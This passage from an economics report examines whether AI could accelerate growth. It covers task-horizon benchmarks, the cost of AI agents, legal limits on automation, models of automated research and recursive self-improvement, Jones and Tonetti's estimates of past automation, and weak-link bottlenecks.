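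Real work is often messier than METR's tasks, too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. Data from inside AI companies may be a better guide. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued in November 2026 that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use show far shorter task lengths than the benchmark. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. His evidence covers only a few months and leaves out Anthropic, which had not published comparable data.

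A machine worker also has to be cheaper than a person. In July 2026, METR compared the cost of using people and AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made much progress. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and the weakest were never worth using. This is a single task and both cost estimates are rough, but it suggests that doubling the spending on an agent does not yet double its useful work, whereas it would if Y = BK.

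People remain closely involved in the work even at AI developers, which might be expected to delegate the most to AI. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed its employees. They found that researchers used the company's models mainly as assistants, with signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also thought AI was the main reason Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so AI can have a large effect even as a tool. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published, and outsiders cannot check these conclusions.

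Much less is known about other firms. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that there are no comparable worldwide data on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. Surveys of how many firms use AI do not measure this, because they count a firm that lets its staff ask a chatbot for advice the same as one that hands over a whole department's work.

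### Ownership, liability and supervision

AI could also remain a tool because people insist on it. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise legal and organisational limits, and Korinek gives examples. The law requires politicians, judges and company officers to be human, and reserves many medical and legal services for human professionals. Some customers will distrust machines, and people may need to keep checking that AI systems act as intended.

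Whether someone owns a machine worker makes no difference to growth by itself. Hanson points out that investors could recover the cost of the machine by owning it, or by lending money to an autonomous machine that repaid its debt. In both cases, the machine's output can pay for more machines. Machine workers add to the workforce even if a company lists them in its accounts as equipment.

Liability and supervision can matter a great deal because they take up people's time. If a doctor has to examine every patient before approving an AI's diagnosis, the number of doctors limits the number of diagnoses. Korinek expects many professionals to become a "human veneer" instead, passing on the AI's advice because their own changes would often make it worse. A doctor who approves a thousand diagnoses a day may satisfy the law but hardly limits output. For growth, then, a legal requirement keeps AI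 a tool only if the time people spend reviewing its work rises in step with the amount it does.

Such rules sacrifice more output as AI improves. Korinek and Suh imagine a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, it begins doing so in year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy loses a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

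That cost would give firms and governments a strong reason to relax the rules. Competition would add to the pressure, and Korinek expects machines to replace consultants and car workers sooner than government employees. Limits are likely to last longest where people care about who does the work as well as its quality. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples.

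## Can AI speed up invention itself?

Machine workers that build more machine workers could raise growth even if technology stopped improving. If they could also do research, technology would improve faster too. How much growth would rise depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and on which research tasks machines can take over.

### Research tools and automated researchers

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders gained a procedure for producing new varieties suited to each locality, which was worth far more than any single improved seed. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in 2019, before chatbots were common. Many kinds of research require slow, expensive searches, such as testing one metal alloy after another, and machine learning can predict which candidates are worth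 testing.

Baily and colleagues sort such inventions by the part of research they improve: observation, analysis, communication or organisation. Generative AI can fill in the damaged parts of a telescope image, find patterns of opinion in huge collections of text, draft a grant application, or help simulate a factory so that engineers need fewer physical tests. It is still unclear whether AI saves time on writing after counting the time spent checking and editing the draft.

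All of these are tools that help each researcher achieve more. In the earlier example with φ = −2, doubling research productivity eventually left the economy with 26 percent more ideas than it would otherwise have had, and growth returned to its old rate. An automated researcher, by contrast, adds to research effort. A company can buy more computers to run more automated researchers, and a better AI model lets each computer do more research. The results of research can then increase research effort, which a tool such as a microscope could not do by itself.

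### Automating research a few tasks at a time

Most automation is partial, because machines take over some research tasks and leave others to people. Aghion and colleagues model this by dividing research into many tasks within the idea production function. The effect of automating some of them depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, every task is essential. If machines take over some tasks and automation then stops, machines become plentiful and the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Researchers can concentrate on those tasks, which speeds up research, but this raises only the level of technology, not its long-run growth rate, unless φ equals 1.

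If the elasticity is exactly 1, the same one-off step raises the growth rate permanently, because capital has become more important to research and the economy can keep accumulating it. Above 1, researchers are not essential, and accumulating equipment would make growth keep accelerating even without further automation. That has not happened, which is a good reason to assume the elasticity is below 1.

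Automation that never stops can raise growth for good even then. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The same researchers spread themselves over fewer and fewer tasks, which works like a steady increase in their number. If λ = 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas is:

g = (growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

With φ = −2 and an elasticity of one-half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers also grows by 3 percent a year, ideas grow by 1.7 percent a year, compared with 1 percent without automation. If the number of researchers stops growing, automation alone keeps ideas growing by 0.7 percent a year.

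Research automation predates AI, however. Machines already sequence genomes and solve equations, so the historical growth rate of 2 percent probably includes some of this effect. To raise growth above that rate, AI would have to automate research faster than earlier machines did.

### The condition for growth without limit

Once machines do all the research, research effort can rise in proportion to the stock of ideas, since better ideas raise output and output pays for more machines. Writing R = c × A, where c is a constant, turns the idea production function into:

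dA/dt = q × (cA)^λ × A^φ = q × c^λ × A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = q × c^λ × A^(λ+φ−1)

This rises as ideas accumulate only if λ + φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, that is the same as:

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The ratio on the left is how much a doubling of research effort eventually adds to the stock of ideas, measured in doublings. With λ = 1 and φ = −2 it is one-third, so doubling research effort adds a third of a doubling, which is the 26 percent from before. If research effort then rises by the same 26 percent, it adds another ninth of a doubling, then a twenty-seventh, and so on. These shrinking gains add up to half a doubling, so the feedback raises the total increase in ideas from 26 percent to 41 percent.

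The table shows how the time needed to double the stock of ideas changes with this ratio, assuming λ = 1.

| λ / (1 − φ) | Each doubling of ideas, compared with the one before | Time to reach infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Takes 4 times as long | Never |
| 1 | Takes equally long | Never |
| 1.2 | Takes 89% as long | 9 years |
| 2 | Takes 71% as long | 3.4 years |

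As with Kremer's population equation, something would stop the acceleration before it reached infinity.

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with the resulting progress in computer chips, farming, medicine and other fields, and found research productivity falling in nearly all of them. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Their figures imply a φ close to the −2 in the example, far too low for the loop to sustain itself.

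Bloom and his co-authors studied human researchers, though, and AI might overcome one of the two reasons ideas can get harder to find. The first is that people have to learn more before they reach the edge of their field, whereas AI can absorb far more of what is known. The second is that the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Aghion and colleagues compare researchers to fishermen, whom AI may help, but write that it "would not change what is in the pond".

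Growth can also run away before machines do everything, provided the elasticity is exactly 1. Suppose machines do a share α of the tasks in ordinary production and β of those in research, and output rises in proportion to ideas. The condition becomes:

β / [(1 − α) × (1 − φ)] > 1

With φ = −2 and α at one-third, the left side reaches only 0.5 even if machines do all the research, which is too low for growth to run away. If α rises to 0.8, growth runs away once machines do more than 60 percent of research. Automating factories and offices therefore strengthens the research loop, because each new idea leads to more investment in machines. (Phil Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof.) With an elasticity below 1, the result no longer holds unless machines eventually take over every task.

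### Why AI software might be different

The ratio can be much higher in one field than in the economy as a whole. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI algorithms, measuring progress by how much less computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. In its central estimate, algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, so the ratio is 1.

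Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table changes only the speed of progress and keeps the original assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
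| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.1 |

The data on research effort are also poor, because AI companies don't publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems that help with research. The available figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the ratio for software is above or below 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives roughly even odds that the software loop alone would be enough to sustain an acceleration.

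Even a ratio above 1 might not be enough, because it applies when all the inputs to research grow together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems. But that workforce also needs computers for experiments and data for training. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments rather than final training runs. If automated researchers had twice as many ideas but no more chips to test them on, research effort would less than double. One attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive.

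Past improvements in algorithms may also have depended on growing computing power. Some of the largest improvements help mainly in very big models. A laboratory that discovered many such improvements at once would have to wait for bigger computers before gaining much from them.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Chips create their own feedback loops, because AI can help engineers design better chips, and AI and robots can help build more of them. Forethought roughly estimates that the chip-design loop has about a 65 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration alone, and the chip-production loop about 80 percent. The chip loops would run more slowly, since chip factories take years to build.

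Weak loops can also reinforce each other, and in Cunningham and colleagues' version their strengths add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6. Suppose also that the money AI brings in adds 0.3 by paying for bigger training runs and more data, and 0.2 by paying for more experiments. Each loop would fade alone, but together they reach 1.1, just enough to sustain an acceleration. The money can come from the whole economy or just from one AI company's customers, and companies already reinvest their growing sales this way.

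*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields. Advances in one field make others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single field would be enough to cause it.

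In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, machines take over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other fields, and output still becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes that software research can be completely automated, which the software industry has not yet shown. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation advances quickly enough, so much depends on how fast machines could take over the hardest tasks.

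### Bottlenecks inside research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) considers a laboratory that can spend a fixed budget on people or machines. How much AI helps depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another.

The table applies his formula, with an elasticity of one-half, to show how much faster the laboratory works than it would with people alone. The columns show how much more a machine achieves per dollar than a person at the tasks machines can do.

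| Share of research tasks done by machines | 10 times as much per dollar | 100 times as much | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |

An AI that did half of all research tasks instantly and for free would make research only four times as fast. That immediate gain would still be extraordinary, but if ideas get harder to find, research would slow again as discoveries accumulate.

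Benjamin Jones also calculates that if AI improves by 1 percent at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1 percent multiplied by machines' share of research spending. When machines do half the tasks and achieve as much per dollar as people, that share is 50 percent. If they achieve a hundred times as much per dollar, it falls to about 9 percent, because most of the budget then goes to people. Further improvement then speeds up research only slightly, unless it lets AI take on new tasks.

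*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes efficiency in AI research, which is like having more researchers of the same ability, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Simple models treat better AI as a larger number of identical researchers. The paper finds it implausible that, as these models imply, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

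### AI in the laboratories in 2026

AI companies reported a rapid change in their own research during 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024.

Producing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make research eight times as fast. AI can write long programs as easily as short ones, and researchers still have to decide what to test and wait for the results.

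Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models' AI research skills, with mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues draw on the reports that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, the models generally did better than people given 8 to 40 hours. But they solved few of the complex debugging problems. Test problems also differ from those that come up when a company trains a real model.

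*Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, draws lessons from four attempts to have AI carry out whole research projects autonomously. The AI showed weaknesses in both research taste (the ability to come up with good ideas) and execution, though four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. An earlier study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2025) was more favourable on taste. AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, although an idea can look promising on paper and still fail when someone tries it.

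Other evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' choices with its researchers' choices at particular points in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so half the time. But choosing the next step is only part of a project, so an AI could do well in this comparison and still fail to produce a sound result by itself.

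OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems grew 100-fold in the six months to July. The company presumably would not have devoted that much computing to them without some benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how large that benefit was.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or more computing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. If algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, as in their central estimate, each extra point must then raise research effort by about 15 percent:

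1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Cunningham and colleagues compared two periods to see how much a point adds in practice. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey by Anthropic, engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

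The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4 percent a point. Faster engineering speeds up only part of research, since experiments take time and computing.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 17 percent. The calculation makes the argument much more precise, but the data are too weak to rule out a loop that is already above the threshold or one that is still far below it.

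Passing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing at all, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

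### From AI research to other inventions

AI could accelerate its own development without speeding up invention in the rest of the economy. Improving an algorithm mostly requires computers, and a program can often test within hours whether a change worked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to undergo runaway improvement first. Mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry might then advance quickly while messier fields barely changed.

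Drug development shows why. Benjamin Jones lists the steps in designing a cancer drug: finding the mutation responsible, working out the structure and function of the protein involved, finding a compound that blocks it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, transformed one of these steps. But suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on patient trials. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, development would still take six years, making it only 1.7 times as fast. To do better, AI would have to find drugs that failed less often in trials, or ways to learn as much from shorter trials.

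Aghion and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence. If physical work remains essential, unlimited intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output. It could still cause rapid growth by inventing much better ways to do the physical work, if physical laws allow enough improvement.

Outside AI companies, most of the evidence concerns how much researchers use AI. Baily and colleagues found that scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Claude than of employment, but this does not show that AI helps them discover more. They also point to a dispute about whether generative AI learns the underlying structure of a subject or only a large collection of rules of thumb. An AI that learns only rules of thumb could save researchers much time but would struggle to discover a new scientific law.

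Progress in AI research could still spread to other fields. Today's models need huge amounts of data to learn a subject, which limits them where data are scarce or experiments are slow. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from a few examples while it worked, that software advance could quickly become useful in laboratories and factories.

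## Do the tasks that stay human hold growth back?

Patient trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development, however fast the other steps become. Most products similarly depend on many kinds of work. If AI does some of that work extremely well and people still have to do the rest, growth depends on how easily the economy can manage with less of the work that people do.

### How a weak link limits output

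The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Improving any other part of the shuttle would not have saved it. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, a 2025 paper, credits Michael Kremer with turning this idea into an economic model in 1993. Jones uses the iPhone as an everyday example. Someone has to design, manufacture, market and sell it, and a failure at any of these steps can destroy much of its value.

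Few weak links are as drastic as an O-ring, because more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far this is possible. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper compared with the others, firms use about σ percent more of it compared with the others. For two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y1 + 0.5/Y2)

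The same formula gives the average speed of a journey with two stages of equal length. If someone who walks both stages switches to a train ten times as fast for the first, their average speed rises 1.8-fold. A train a hundred times as fast raises it 1.98-fold, and even an instant one could only double it, because the second walk still takes just as long. Likewise, unlimited output of one task can only double total output here.

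With an elasticity of 1, total output would have no ceiling. A tenfold increase in one task would raise it 3.2-fold, and a hundredfold increase would raise it tenfold.

Weak links can also slow growth gradually, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. His best-known example was a string quartet, which needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with other wages, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of spending.

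In the two-task example, if output of one task grows by 5 percent a year and output of the other by 0.5 percent, total output grows by about 2.75 percent at first. But the fast task keeps getting cheaper, so its share of spending falls and its progress adds less to total growth. Growth slows to about 1.8 percent after 20 years and to less than 1 percent after 50.

### What unlimited AI would add

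Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now earn a share s of national income, output rises by the factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is below 1, the production equation raises each task's output to a negative power. At the start, the terms for the two groups of tasks can be written as their income shares, s and 1 − s. As the first group's output grows without limit, its term falls toward zero, leaving 1 − s. Converting that back into total output gives the formula.

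Software earns about 2 percent of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so cognitive work's share of GDP, s, is one-third.

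| Tasks with unlimited output | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (one-third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 85% of the economy | 2.3 | 6.7 | 296 |

The estimated gain depends heavily on the elasticity σ. The investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives says in *The Slow Singularity* that the January version of the paper used 0.5 for cognitive labour and found a gain of 50 percent. The March version used 0.3, which gives 19 percent, although the paper reports 18.

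The Conversable Economist also reports a gain of 19 percent, but for AI that replaces half of economic inputs instead of a third. At an elasticity of 0.3, replacing half would give a gain of 35 percent. The gain would be 19 percent only if the elasticity were about 0.2, so the summary either misstates the share or draws on a calculation with stronger bottlenecks.

The formula also holds output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people and machines already there, total output would rise by 78 percent instead of 19, in the case of cognitive labour with an elasticity of 0.3. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the 19 percent figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the decades after.

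These are all one-time gains. Spread over ten years, a 19 percent gain would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, and a 50 percent gain about 4 points. Growth would then fall back unless machines took over more tasks.

### Seventy years of automation

Computers and other machines have improved enormously, yet American growth has not faded as Baumol's cost disease would suggest. Jones and Tonetti think this is because machines kept taking over more tasks, and they used American data since 1950 to measure how much that mattered.

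In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose the cheaper one. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to that of the worker. At that moment the firm saves nothing, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Their main equation is:

growth of total factor productivity = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

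The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and any progress unrelated to automation, such as better products. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises measured labour productivity even if nobody has become better at anything. Jones and Tonetti subtracted this gain to estimate the baseline, so they had to know how quickly automation had spread.

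No statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, a chatbot that searches and summarises sources. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, such as engine assembly and factory management in the car industry. Every task had to exist in 1950 as well as today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. The chatbot then estimated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals.

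By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average human task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. Human walking and vision improved over millions of years of evolution, but people never evolved to do complicated arithmetic.

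Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital earned 35 percent of income on average. The estimated baseline was −0.1 percent a year, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Nearly all productivity growth therefore came from using fast-improving machines for a growing share of the work.

They estimate that without any new automation after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks, and that progress would have mattered less and less.

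The losses are smaller for individual industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 57 percent of later productivity growth in car manufacturing, about half in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing. One reason is that the economy-wide calculation starts in 1950, which leaves more time for the losses to build up.

### What if the chatbot was wrong?

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" and their results preliminary. They tested other values of σ and then an automation rate half as high as the chatbot's. In the table, the baseline is the highest value consistent with their assumptions, and the other figures are the lowest.

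| American private business since 1950 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, percent a year | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

The historical finding holds up fairly well at a lower elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, productivity would have fallen without further automation, so the loss exceeds 100 percent.

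Halving the automation rate weakens the finding far more. The minimum lead of machines' improvement over people's almost disappears, and the baseline could account for nearly all productivity growth. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, since 0.1 is only a minimum, but we could no longer conclude that from the data.

An error of that size is easy to imagine, because the automation rate would be half as high if machines had done 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent. The list also leaves out work that appeared after 1950, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat this as a new way of doing an old task. But if people kept acquiring new tasks, as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest, a list of old tasks could make automation look faster than it was.

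The estimates have already changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports that machines improved 5 percent a year faster than people and attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the chatbot exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal inconsistent answers but not a mistake the chatbot makes every time, so checking a sample of tasks against historical records would be a better test.

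### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Machines then become cheaper than people at more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They also assume that new ideas get harder to find, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, as in this report's earlier worked example.

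In one simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth.

In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If no task has to stay human, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. In a newer run that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

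The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, faster than the American economy grew in the first half of the 2020s. The intervals in the simulation are therefore more useful than its calendar dates. Growth is near 10 percent about 20 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers, and runaway growth comes less than 20 years after that.

Growth in the distant future depends on the last few tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be needed for several decades to help a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewire an old building or run a kindergarten class. If people had to do 5 percent of tasks forever, unlimited machines for the rest would multiply output by about 3.6 if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks,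 which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. AI could therefore leave the economy much richer but growing more slowly than it is now.

That 0.5 percent is a guess. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today is at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate was in 1950, and answer "probably not much". Their simulations in which some tasks always stay human look almost the same as the others for decades, so the guess matters mainly in the very long run.

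### The strength of the feedback

If machines eventually take over nearly every task but never quite the last one, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (the capital form of phi). Suppose total output rises by 1 percent. The extra output pays for more research, which leads to better machines, more automation and more investment. In the end, these raise output per person by a further Φ percent. The formula is:

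Φ = λ / (1 − φ) × (θℓ + θk × s / (1 − s))

The first part, the eventual effect of extra research on the stock of ideas, is again one-third. The terms θℓ and θk measure how much new ideas improve people and machines, and s is now capital's share of income, about 36 percent. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra machines that firms buy as output rises.

If AI continues past patterns, Φ is 0.95. Each round of feedback is slightly smaller than the one before, so growth does not run away. With population growth n of 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows at:

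Φ × n / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1% / 0.05 = 19%

Even the cautious simulation therefore heads towards a growth rate of 19 percent, far above anything in American history. It gets there extremely slowly, because the feedback is only just too weak to sustain itself. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to Φ and to population growth. If Φ were 0.9, growth would settle at 9 percent, and if the population stopped growing, income per person would eventually stop growing too.

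If every machine improves as computers did, Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the last. A rough formula then puts runaway growth 23 years away, but in the full simulation it takes about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, which hold output back until machines do almost everything.

The forecast of accelerating growth, like the historical finding, depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the automation rate were half as high and the other numbers stayed the same, Φ would fall from about 0.95 to about 0.6, and growth would eventually settle near 1.3 percent. A proper recalculation might give a different result, because the lower rate would leave some past growth unexplained.

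### How easily can one task replace another?

Jones and Tonetti take their elasticity of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' 2022 review of many studies. They also cite Oberfield and Raval, who estimated 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young, who found about 0.4 to 0.5.

All of these studies measured how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task replaces another. A firm can replace a cashier with a self-checkout machine, but it still has to take payment. Part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over whole tasks in this way, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, though nobody knows by how much.

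For an economy that continues past patterns, Jones and Tonetti provide an approximation that shows how much σ matters:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7 / (1 − σ)) / 3

The 0.5 is people's yearly improvement, the 1.7 is the automation rate and the 3 is the growth rate of total output, all in percent. By this formula, Φ passes 1 when the elasticity σ is only about 0.32. If σ is 0.5, Φ is 1.3 and growth eventually accelerates without limit. If σ is 0.1, Φ is 0.8 and growth settles at about 4 percent.

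The existing estimates of σ are therefore too imprecise to show whether past patterns of automation would eventually lead to runaway growth. They matter less for the coming decades, because even with Φ at 1.3, the rough timing formula puts runaway growth more than 150 years away. How fast machines improve has a much larger effect on timing.

The income earned by computers also suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of private business income earned by computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1. The figures come from statistics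 published in 2024, so they provide little evidence about AI systems that can do whole jobs.

The elasticity may also change over time. In the space of a few months, a company has to work with its existing products and procedures, but over decades it can redesign them to need less of whatever is scarce, as banks did when online accounts reduced the need for branch staff. Weak links would therefore limit growth less in the long run than in the short run.

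But the elasticity could also fall as AI spreads. Suppose some products need mostly computer work and others mostly physical work. At first, cheap computer work lets customers switch towards the first kind of product, so replacing physical work with computer work looks easy. Once those products are plentiful, further gains depend on the second kind, where computer work is a poor replacement for physical work. An elasticity estimated early would be too high for later on.

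### A model with weaker bottlenecks

The research group Epoch AI used a model called GATE and reached a very different conclusion. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in this model can exceed 20 percent a year even when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

GATE does include weak links, but its default settings imply an elasticity of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's. At that value, unlimited output from tasks that earn 30 percent of income would raise total output by about 73 percent, the same gain as three years of 20 percent growth. Weak links therefore allow very fast growth at 30 percent automation if the change happens within a few years, but that growth would not last unless AI took over more tasks.

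AI spreads so quickly in GATE partly because investors spend so much on it. In the default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned for their Stargate data centres. The model predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious by assuming that AI companies would capture only part of the benefits of their research, that investors would be unsure how much work AI could ever do, and that workers could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. These additions make the result more convincing, but the model leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the robots needed for physical work. They conclude that people should not be confident either that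 explosive growth will happen or that it cannot.

### Weak links in software and radiology

Weak links can also appear within a single industry. Before a program can be released, someone has to decide what to build, write the code, check that the parts work together and fix what does not. Faster coding leaves much of the other work to do.

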